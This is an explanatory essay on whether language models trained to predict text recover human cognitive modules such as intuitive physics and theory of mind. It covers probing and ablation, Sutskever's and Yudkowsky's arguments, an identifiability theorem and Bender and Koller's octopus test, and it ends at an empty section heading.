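# Can a model trained to predict human text recover the mind's specialised machinery?

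## What it would mean to recover cognitive modules from text

Developers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numerical weights in a neural network until it assigns high probability to whatever comes next in a very large body of human writing. People understand the world using abilities that many psychologists attribute to partly separate mental systems, or modules. One is intuitive physics, the everyday expectations about how objects move, support each other, collide and persist. Another is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others, including false beliefs. A third is a grasp of which variables influence which, which lets a person say what would follow from an intervention. Researchers disagree about whether predicting text could rebuild such abilities inside a network, and whether the network would then be divided into parts, as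 the human brain appears to be.

Suppose the training text includes millions of stories about mistaken beliefs. In one of them, Max leaves his chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and his sister moves it to the cupboard. The next sentence begins "Max comes home hungry and opens the". Most writers would continue with "drawer", because Max thinks the chocolate is there. A network that also predicts "drawer" could have learned to do so in more than one way. It might keep a record of what Max has and hasn't seen, or it might have learned that the first container in such stories tends to be mentioned again at the end. Both methods predict equally well as long as the stories follow that pattern.

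### Next-token prediction

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic training step. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is often but not always a word. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and passes the error back through the network to adjust the weights.

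The usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode the true next token. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and 1/4 takes two. If writers continue "The cat brushed against the cup and it..." with "fell" half the time, "tipped" a quarter of the time and "wobbled" a quarter of the time, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities needs ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits on average, the lowest possible for this sentence. A model that puts 80 per cent on "fell" and 10 per cent on each of the others needs about 1.82 bits, even though "fell" is the most likely word. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches how often people write each continuation, which may differ from how often cups actually fall, tip or wobble.

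In Max's story, a model that gives "drawer" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits on that token, while one that goes by where the chocolate actually is and gives "drawer" only 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits. That is a large gap for one token. But if only one token in ten thousand depended on somebody's false belief (an invented figure, for scale), getting it right would lower the average loss by about 0.0003 bits per token. Training therefore favours tracking beliefs, though perhaps only weakly, and a simpler rule that also predicts "drawer" would lower the loss by the same amount.

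### Text alone

A text-only model is trained on text, without images, sound or action. Post-training is training after next-token prediction. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

Today's frontier models learn from text, images and a great deal of post-training, and any of these could explain why one can predict where Max will look or which way a stack of blocks will topple. Pictures and video show falling objects directly. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers, whereas next-token prediction rewards likely ones, so it changes what the network learns to do. Mahowald and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers had already moved from simply scaling up word prediction to more targeted methods, because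 scale had improved reasoning and world knowledge less consistently than grammar. A frontier model's success therefore doesn't show whether text alone would have been enough, though a failure would be somewhat more informative, since the model had more than text to learn from.

The direct test needs a model trained only to predict the next token of text. Such models are hard to test because they may continue a question with another question instead of answering it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose instruction-tuned models to get reliable answers, and cite earlier findings that instruction tuning leaves a model's internal circuits largely intact. That seems a fair working assumption for light tuning, but it is harder to extend to a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

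### What counts as a module

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" a strict sense in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine features of a module, which include being fast, automatic and confined to one subject matter. Fodor cared most about informational encapsulation, which means that a module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows while it processes its input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently pointed arrowheads still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because vision does not use what the viewer has learned. Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this but reasoning did not. By his standard, much of people's thinking about minds or falling objects was never modular, so it would be hard to fault a text-only model for lacking a module for it.

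Evolutionary psychologists define a module less strictly. In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby describe the mind as a collection of minicomputers, each dedicated to one problem and equipped with a "crib sheet" of assumptions about it. Assumptions about beliefs and desires help in predicting a person but mislead in predicting a rock, so two programs with different crib sheets can outperform one. A module in this sense is defined mainly by its specialised function, and it is a further claim that the crib sheets are a product of evolution.

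Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two camps spent nearly forty years discussing different things. They say Fodor was describing parts of the mind that lie outside a person's knowledge and control, while evolutionary psychologists were describing which mechanism performs which function. Describing the physical tissue is a third level of analysis. These distinctions also matter for artificial networks, because a specialised function need not have its own set of neurons.

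Neuroscientists tend to work at that physical level. They use "module" to mean a part that does one kind of job and that an injury can disable while leaving other jobs intact. This sense of the word is the easiest to apply to a language model.

### The human networks

Han and colleagues use four brain networks as their human standard. These networks support language, formal reasoning, thinking about other minds and thinking about physical events. Researchers find such networks with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They usually use a localizer, a pair of tasks as alike as possible except for the ability of interest. They run the localizer on each individual because a network's exact position varies from person to person, and averaging many brains blurs the boundaries between neighbouring areas.

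For language, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, recommend comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of pronounceable non-words. Within a few minutes of scanning, this contrast identifies frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left. The theory-of-mind localizer in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Both kinds of story involve a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the first involves a mental state. For physics, participants in *Precise functional connections between the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and areas recruited* watched videos of unstable block towers and judged either where the blocks would land or whether more of them were blue or yellow. The multiple demand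 network, in frontal and parietal cortex, responds to hard tasks of many kinds, including mathematics and logic. Researchers often locate it by comparing brain activity when people remember eight locations in a grid with activity when they remember only four.

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task needs it. The review *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Social Communication* describes a patient with damage in a medial frontal area that several fMRI studies had linked to theory of mind. The patient was given a battery of theory-of-mind tests and showed no deficit on any of them. Injuries can also support a link. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) reports two patients whose shared damage lay almost entirely in the left temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.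 Both failed to take another person's belief into account unless explicitly asked what that person thought or would do.

The case for a separate language network is the strongest of the four. Fedorenko and colleagues review evidence that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, reason and work out what others think when the damage is mostly restricted to language areas. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, object that the localizer is circular, because it defines the network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for selectivity. Fedorenko and colleagues use separate data for the two steps, which answers the statistical part of that objection, and the aphasia evidence doesn't depend on the localizer. The objection that reading isolated sentences is a narrow sample of language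 is harder to dismiss.

Physical reasoning is less clearly separate. Maione and Liu (2026), in *Distinct and shared neural resources*, scanned 28 adults and found that the regions most engaged by physical rather than social events responded just as strongly to the difficulty of a spatial memory task. But *Shaping the physical world to our ends* identifies a left parietal area that physical reasoning engages and abstract puzzles do not. Causal inference may have no network of its own. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* found no brain region that responded more to causal than to unconnected stories across different topics. On that evidence, a model without one general "causal module" would be consistent with the human pattern.

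### Four grades of recovery

To say that a model has recovered a human ability could mean any of the following.

1. It gives the same answers as people.
2. It represents the same variables, such as where Max believes the chocolate is or how heavy a block is.
3. It gets from those variables to its answers by the same mechanism.
4. It has the same division into parts, so that different kinds of reasoning depend on different components, along roughly the lines found in people.

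The weakest claim is that a model's answers match people's. In Max's story, his sister moves his chocolate from the drawer to the cupboard while he is away, and people say he will look in the drawer. The rule "name the first container" gives the same answer without any representation of a belief. But if Max watches through the window as his sister moves the chocolate, people answer "cupboard", while the rule still gives "drawer".

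Two systems can also represent the same variables but use different mechanisms. Suppose two programs calculate how long a cup takes to fall from a shelf 1.25 metres above the floor, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. One uses the formula t = √(2h/g) and gets half a second. The other moves the cup down in steps of a thousandth of a second, updating its speed and position until it reaches the floor, and gets almost the same answer. Both programs represent height and time, but only the stepwise one extends easily to a cup that hits a chair on the way down.

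A network can share the mind's mechanism without sharing its division into modules. Suppose the network needs two numbers, p for a physical quantity and b for a belief. It can store each in its own unit, or it can store p + b in one unit and p − b in another, then recover p as half their sum and b as half their difference. Every later step may be identical, but in the second arrangement damage to either unit impairs the network's handling of both physics and belief.

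A network could also divide its work as the mind does without using the same mechanisms, so the requirements on the list don't strictly build on one another. Physics problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. A network might therefore route them to different components by vocabulary and answer both with shortcuts. Han and colleagues had to rule this out before interpreting the separate neurons they found as a division of reasoning. There is even less reason to require a match in physical position, since position varies between people. Fedorenko and colleagues report that after early damage to the left hemisphere, a language network can develop in the right with no discernible effect on behaviour.

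### Looking inside a network

We can observe a model's answers without looking inside it, but everything else on the list requires evidence about its activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes an input.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a variable from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, gives the standard form as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are weights the researcher fits, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. To look for Max's belief, a researcher would run thousands of such stories through the model, label each with what the character believes, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the test stories means the activations contain information about the belief.

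The model may not use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing with nothing downstream that draws on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many different probes can reach the same accuracy by reading different directions in the activations. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which direction, if any, the model relies on. Brain scans have a similar limitation, since they can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it.

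One remedy is to remove the information and test whether the model's predictions get worse. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) discusses a method for this called amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. The researcher fits a linear probe for a property, erases the direction it reads, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the property. The researcher then compares the effect on the model's predictions with the effect of erasing equally many random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap after splitting activations into smaller features. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed that output far more often than disabling the same number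 that mattered only to the probe.

Disabling or replacing part of a network's activity in this way is called ablation. A researcher might set chosen neurons to zero, to their average value, or to the values they take on a slightly different problem. But the damage can be too broad. In one of the models in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe could read spatial information, but removing the relevant directions did not affect spatial performance specifically, because the information was entangled with the model's general capacity.

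Even when an ablation impairs only one task, the model may not have a separate part for that task. Suppose that ablating one set of neurons, A, cuts accuracy on belief stories from 90 to 60 per cent and leaves accuracy on block-tower puzzles at 90. The belief stories may simply be more fragile, so that almost any damage would impair them first. Finding a second set, B, whose ablation impairs the puzzles but spares the stories would address this problem. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is strong evidence that the model is divided into parts. It is much weaker evidence about how those parts work, since two separate collections of shortcuts would produce the same pattern.

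Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, found a double dissociation in 80 people with brain lesions. They used scans of healthy volunteers to map the probability that each point in the brain belonged to the multiple demand network or the language network, and weighted each patient's lesion by both maps. More damage to the multiple demand network went with a greater loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (r = −0.30), while damage to the language network did not predict that loss (r = 0.04). Language damage did predict worse verbal fluency, measured by how many words patients could produce beginning with a given letter (r = −0.28), and multiple demand damage did not. These correlations are modest, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between patients, and damage from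 strokes and tumours is not confined to one network. In an artificial network, the experimenter can silence an exact set of neurons, run the same problems, then switch those neurons back on and try a different set.

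## The view that predicting text requires modelling what produced it

Whoever wrote the story about Max and his chocolate imagined a boy, a drawer and a sister, and worked out what the boy would believe. People who expect text prediction to recover much of human thought start from facts like this. The causes of a text, including the events it describes and the thoughts of its writer, leave regularities in the words. They argue that the more accurately a model predicts the words, the more of these causes it has to represent.

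Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this view in two interviews in March 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. People act as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so he expected prediction to recover those as well. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he called text "a projection of the world" and gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page (Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). If there are eight suspects, a model that gives each a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits to encode the name, while one that uses the clues to give the culprit a probability of 0.9 needs only 0.15 bits.

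In a detective novel, the culprit's name appears on the page because the novelist planned it, and no murder took place. A model could therefore improve some of its predictions of that name by learning how novelists hide their culprits. Similarly, most sentences about a dropped cup depend on what the writer expects the cup to do, and only indirectly on how real cups fall. This is hardly a drawback for recovering human abilities, because intuitive physics is itself a set of human expectations.

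OpenAI had an early sign that prediction could uncover a hidden cause. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024), its researcher Alec Radford trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Without being trained to, the network also became very good at telling happy reviews from angry ones. Sutskever told Huang that a single neuron tracked the sentiment. Sentiment is a real hidden variable, but it is easy to infer because angry reviewers use angry words. A character's false belief can be harder to infer because it may leave no trace in the text until he acts on it, for example by opening the wrong cupboard.

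### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it, so training on human text need not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. He supposed that the internet contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, for instance 89 × 97 = 8,633, but a model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find the factors. With primes of 300 digits, multiplication is still trivial for a computer, but factorising the product is extremely hard. A model that can't factorise it needs nearly 1,000 bits to encode the first prime, while one that can needs almost none.

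His other examples are closer to ordinary writing. Scientists report a result after running the experiment, but a model that has read only the methods section must predict the result. Writers can also spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of processing steps per token.

Predicting people's mistakes can also require modelling what produced them. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 38 = 26 because she always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger. A model that only calculates correct answers will predict hers badly, and so will one that is merely bad at arithmetic. To predict them well, a model has to infer her rule from her earlier answers. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

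These examples establish that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writers' ability, but not that a network will improve that far. One commenter on the post pointed out that people would also gain by predicting lottery numbers, from which we learn very little about people. A learner with limited resources will use them where they reduce its errors most, and factorising enormous numbers is a poor use of them. The pupil's subtraction seems a better guide to what a network might learn, because her rule is simple and many pupils share it.

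### How much a hidden fact is worth

Suppose a story reads, "Ana put the coin under the cup and answered the phone. When she came back and lifted the cup, the coin was". A model that doesn't represent hidden objects as persisting might give "there" and "gone" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that does might give "there" 0.95. When "there" comes next, the second model saves log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits. If the coin is gone one time in twenty, the average saving is nearer 0.71 bits, but 0.93 will do for a rough calculation.

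As with false beliefs, modelling object persistence lowers the average loss only slightly, by less than 0.0001 bits per token if one token in 10,000 depends on it. But a training run of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion such tokens, so the total saving is about 0.93 billion bits, or 116 megabytes.

Because the average is tiny, a low loss is poor evidence about any particular ability. Two models could have the same loss to three decimal places when only one had learned that hidden objects persist. Whether the fact is worth learning depends on the total, which is large. Sutskever thinks of prediction as compression, and told Huang that compressing data really well means extracting all its hidden secrets. A million weights stored at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits. If a million weights were enough to keep track of hidden objects (again an invented figure), they would save nearly sixty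 times as many bits as they take up.

A rarer fact, one that matters once in a billion tokens, comes up 10,000 times in the same run and saves only about 9,300 bits, a little more than a kilobyte. A general fact saves more because it applies to many situations, such as coins under cups, keys in pockets and children in the next room, and the savings add up. This is perhaps the best quantitative reason to expect text prediction to produce something like intuitive physics.

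Training, however, adjusts the weights a little after each batch of text rather than working from totals. In a batch of a million tokens, about a hundred would depend on object persistence, and each would change the weights about as much as any other token that the model predicts equally badly. That effect shrinks as the prediction improves. If a crude rule about the phrase "lifted the cup" already raises the probability of "there" to 0.9, it has gained 0.85 of the 0.93 bits, and a better method could gain only the remaining 0.08. Whether real networks go on to find a better method is a separate question.

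Sutskever told Huang that models trained only on text know that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about colour gradually gets into what people write. He estimated that a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, and argued that what is hard to learn from a few billion words may become easier with trillions. In his view, there is an "exchange rate" between text and vision, and few things are strictly impossible to learn from text. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he still described the training text as people's projection of the world onto text. But he also thought that models generalise far worse than people do, and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows less but knows it more deeply. By his account, then, accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the kind of understanding people have.

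### A theorem about hidden concepts

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that next-token prediction recovers the concepts behind a text. This is a question of identifiability, which is whether unlimited data would determine the hidden variables and what ambiguity would remain.

They assume that a set of hidden concepts, c, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. Each concept takes one of a limited number of values, and the concepts can influence one another in any pattern without loops. The probability of seeing x followed by y is then

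p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c),

where the sum runs over every combination of concept values. In Max's story one concept might be where he believes the chocolate is and another where it really is. Each can be "drawer" or "cupboard", which makes four combinations. The equation also implies that once the concepts are known, the earlier text gives no further help with the next token. Real text contains unusual names to repeat and quotations to finish, so the "concepts" would have to include a good deal that nobody would normally call a concept.

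The network assigns each possible next token a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Here f(x) is the list of activations in its final layer and g(y) is a list of weights for the token y. Liu and colleagues assume unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, so that these probabilities equal the true ones. For any combination of concepts c, Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y).

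They average this equation over all the combinations, weighting each by its probability given the token alone, and then subtract the same equation for a reference token. The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of log posteriors, where the posterior is the probability of each combination given the text so far. The second term becomes a constant, and the third is an unwanted remainder.

The *diversity condition* lets them solve for f(x). If the final layer has 4,096 activations, there must be 4,097 tokens whose weights differ from one another in 4,096 independent directions. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, this is easy to accept. *Near-invertibility* is meant to deal with the remainder. It requires the text so far and the next token together to leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Formally, 1 − p(c* | x, y) = ε, where c* is the most probable combination and ε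 is close to zero. The proof also requires that the chosen tokens point to nearly the same concepts as one another, and that swapping one for another barely changes the log posteriors. The result is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b.

The bracket lists the log posterior of every combination, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. For Max, each of the network's final activations would be a fixed weighted sum of the log probabilities of the four combinations, plus a constant. The network would then represent the right variables, including his belief, even though nobody had labelled beliefs in the training data.

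### How far the theorem reaches

Near-invertibility is a strong assumption about text, because the same words can fit different mental states. "Max opened the cupboard" could describe a boy who thinks the chocolate is there, wants a plate or is tidying up. Liu and colleagues themselves accept that a speaker's intention or tone may never show in the words, and intentions are central to theory of mind. Sceptics go further and deny that text comes close to determining what it is about.

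Liu and colleagues roughly checked this condition. They trained 27 probes for 27 concepts, turned the outputs into a single set of probabilities, and used the remaining uncertainty as a stand-in for ε, though they caution that it isn't an estimate of the true ε. This value was below about 0.75 in only 5 per cent of cases, whereas the theorem needs a value near zero. They also argue that the remainder is small because |log ε| multiplied by another measured quantity is small. But the logarithm of 0.75 is small because 0.75 is fairly close to 1, so the check gives little support to near-invertibility.

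The proof also has a weak step. When ε is zero, Liu and colleagues drop the remainder because the correct combination of concepts has probability 1, and log 1 = 0. But the average also covers every other combination compatible with the next token alone. If the earlier text rules those out, their log probabilities are minus infinity. The step is sound when the token alone determines the concepts. Otherwise the result depends on requiring that the chosen tokens imply nearly the same concepts, and that requirement shrinks the weights on the log posteriors as well as the remainder.

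A small example shows that the linear formula can overstate a change in the log ratio of two tokens' probabilities by more than a factor of two. Suppose "drawer" and "cupboard" are equally common beliefs. When one token appears, the belief is "drawer" 60 per cent of the time, and when a reference token appears, each belief is equally likely. Now suppose the earlier text changes from making "drawer" 99 per cent likely to making "cupboard" 99 per cent likely. The linear formula gives a change of 1.33 bits in the log ratio, but direct calculation gives 0.57. The gap widens as the text becomes more decisive, so the exact form of the theorem is doubtful whenever single tokens are weak evidence about the concepts.

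A simpler argument still supports much of this view. If a difference in Max's belief changes the probabilities of the next token, a perfect predictor's activations must differ too, or its predictions would be wrong. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves a general version of this, and also that a perfect predictor can discard anything that doesn't affect the next token. For example, while the story describes the kitchen, Max's belief may not affect the next word, so the network could ignore it until the words "opens the" and then work it out from the earlier text.

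Liu and colleagues also tested some consequences of the theorem on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families. They used 27 sets of word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", "accept" and "accepted", or "Austria" and "Vienna". For each set they computed the average difference between the activations for the two words, and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the words apart. The direction of the average difference closely matched the classifier's direction within each set, and much less so across sets. The match held when the two steps used different word pairs, and they compared it with a baseline that used shuffled labels. This is evidence that the models represent grammar, translation and simple word relations linearly. It is only a weak test of the theorem's particular formula, since many other accounts would predict the same alignment, and none of the pairs involves a hidden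 object or a false belief. The theorem also covers only the final layer, although earlier studies often found concepts represented in the middle layers.

Even if the theorem held exactly, it wouldn't determine which concepts cause which. Rain makes people carry umbrellas, but the probability of seeing both is the same whether one calculates it as p(rain) × p(umbrella | rain) or as p(umbrella) × p(rain | umbrella). Liu and colleagues allow any causal graph without loops, and their result concerns only the probabilities. They suggest separating the mixed concepts as a first step towards finding the graph, but leave this to future work.

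A network can reach the lowest possible loss without a modular layout. Hong proves that any invertible linear mixing of the activations leaves the predictions unchanged, provided the output weights undo the mixing. Such a mixing can spread every concept across every activation. For example, a network that stores a physical quantity p and a belief b as p + b and p − b can predict exactly as well as one that stores them separately. If trained networks do have separate parts for physics and beliefs, something other than the lowest possible loss must explain it, such as the network's architecture or the path that training takes.

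### Predicting people without thinking like them

Yudkowsky argues that predicting all the text on the internet is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if training produced a human way of thinking. Someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, for example, is mostly not doing anything that resembles being a handaxe. On this view, a model could answer as a person would, and even represent human beliefs and expectations, using mechanisms quite different from those of the human mind.

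The commenter who raised the lottery objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input. In this commenter's view, brains and models differ in what they predict, how they are built and what resources they have. Limited resources could even lead a model to use human methods. If a pupil reliably makes the same subtraction error, carrying out her faulty procedure may be the way to predict it that uses the fewest resources. This seems right for a short procedure whose steps appear on the page, but it is harder to extend to the processing that lets her see that a stack of books is about to topple.

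Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky's post that a language model is best thought of as a predictor. He asked whether the model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. He proposed having a model predict the outcome of a news story both directly and by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step, then comparing the results. If the second approach works better, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing the steps that people write down. Christiano expected each approach to be better in some ways, because a model also picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories. He thought that a perfect predictor would have little use for human steps, but that a model could transform the world long before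 it came close to perfect.

The second possibility had some support in 2023, when Sutskever told Patel that models were much better at reasoning in several steps when they could "think out loud". But those models had gone through post-training, and writing out the steps also gives a model more computation. People also write down only some of their reasoning. Textbooks are full of worked algebra, but hardly anyone explains how they knew that a cup would fall or that a friend was annoyed. Copying written reasoning could therefore recover deliberate thought more readily than the quick judgements that psychologists attribute to intuitive physics and theory of mind.

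Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) answers the common objection that a language model is "just" predicting the next token. He argues that a model that learned by predicting tokens needn't be thinking about which token tends to follow which, and he compares it to the human brain. Evolution shaped the brain by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet people don't experience doing a sum as predicting sensory input.

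His main example comes from Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents the count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Training the model to predict text produced this arrangement, but nobody could have worked it out from the training objective alone.

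The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the training objective rules out a world model. Alexander goes further and thinks a network probably learns a world model much like a person's. The analogy with evolution can't establish that, because natural selection has produced very different minds in octopuses and people. His line-break example is also a reason for caution, because the network counts correctly but uses a method that no writer put into the text.

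## The view that text leaves out information a learner needs

Some researchers think that text leaves out too much information for a learner to work back from words to what produced them. People who expect prediction to recover human abilities assume that a learner can do this. Someone who writes about a rope has usually seen ropes and pulled on them, and has a reason for mentioning this one, but the text contains only the word "rope". If the missing information was never in the text, even a perfect learner couldn't recover it.

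### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated this view in *Climbing towards NLU* with a story that researchers still argue about. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

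Bender and Koller think the octopus could keep up small talk, because such conversations mainly need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus couldn't follow the instructions, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B did to similar messages. A accepts this as a sensible answer because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because a useful answer requires it to connect words with things and reason about those things.

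Bender and Koller also give two plainer examples. One model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, but never sees what any program outputs, and then has to run a program. Another learns from English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They acknowledge that both tests are absurdly unfair, because the training data never links the code to its results or the word "dog" to a dog.

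### How much rests on the definition of meaning

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent behind an expression. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, so these definitions almost directly imply that a system with access only to text can't learn meaning.

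Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts this conclusion under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it has no implications for tasks that take place entirely in text. A translation program could build a detailed model of the world from text and use it to translate every sentence, and by such a definition it would still be working without meaning. Similarly, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if programs that had never seen sentences paired with their translations came to translate as well as programs that had.

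*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference to show that whether a text-only model captures meaning depends on how meaning is defined. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. A text-only model lacks meaning if meaning is reference alone, but its internal representations may carry some meaning if sense counts too.

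If our world had an exact mirror image, people included, its writers would produce practically the same books as ours, but their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. Text alone therefore can't show a learner which side "left" refers to. It can still teach the learner that three left turns at right angles leave you facing the same way as one right turn, since that is true in both worlds.

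A model could therefore match human answers without having reference in Bender and Koller's sense. It is less clear whether it could represent the same variables as people. A network might contain a quantity that rises and falls with the weight of the block the text describes, and philosophers disagree about whether that quantity would thereby represent weight. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the idea that a match in structure is enough for representation, which Søgaard had used in a 2023 reply to Bender and Koller's octopus argument.

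But Bender and Koller also claim that the octopus's use of language will eventually diverge from a real speaker's, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. If they are right, a text-only model couldn't even match human answers reliably.

### Replies to the octopus

The bear example may be a poor test of whether text leaves out information a learner needs. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (Sugawara and Tsugita, 2023) reports Sahlgren and Carlsson's reply that a web-trained model's training data may include how to fend off a bear with a stick. A and B mostly discuss their daily lives, so the octopus might fail because it has never heard about bears rather than because it has never seen one. Bender and Koller let it listen for as long as it likes, but more small talk wouldn't help.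 It also doesn't have to memorise every reply if it can combine what it knows. A learner that knows points pierce skin and stones sharpen wood could begin to work out an answer to A.

Sugawara and Tsugita add that failing the test wouldn't show a lack of understanding, since people can fail such tests too. For example, the real B might have no good advice about bears.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, compares the octopus to the early astronomers, who predicted the movements of the planets before anyone knew what moved them. Many theories fitted their observations, and a preference for simpler ones helped them choose. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. It shares part of that world, such as the tides and the change from day to night, and could notice which words go with them. Guerzhoy calls this a kind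 of cheating, but asks whether constants such as π might serve the same purpose in conversations about mathematics. The argument seems a good answer to the claim that reconstruction is hopeless, though it needs a learner whose idea of simplicity suits the world, and the astronomers had the advantage of seeing the planets.

One of Bender and Koller's predictions has already failed. They asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model that learns only from text. Guerzhoy cites later work in which small networks learned addition. Arithmetic is a favourable case, however, because it consists of relations between numbers, which a learner can check against one another using only text. A learner can't check the meaning of a word like "rope" in quite the same way.

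*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a reply based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words and pictures. If one network is trained only on text and another only on images, a simple linear map can bring the first network's embedding of a word close to the second's embedding of the matching picture. Text therefore seems to preserve many of the similarities and differences between visible things. But fitting such a map usually requires some words already matched to pictures, and the octopus has no such matches.

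Bender and Koller also draw on research into how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking families learned Mandarin speech sounds from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. This suggests that children need interaction, but it is weak evidence that they fail to learn because information is missing. The broadcasts contained the Mandarin sounds, and the television ones also showed pictures, but the babies still didn't learn the sounds.

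The dispute continues. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes Bender and Hanna as writing in 2025 that models only manipulate the form of language, and rejects that view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided, although models can now work out, for example, that someone who praises a colleague only for being on time may not think highly of him. Many of today's models have had post-training, which Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover.

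### Learning meaning from assertions

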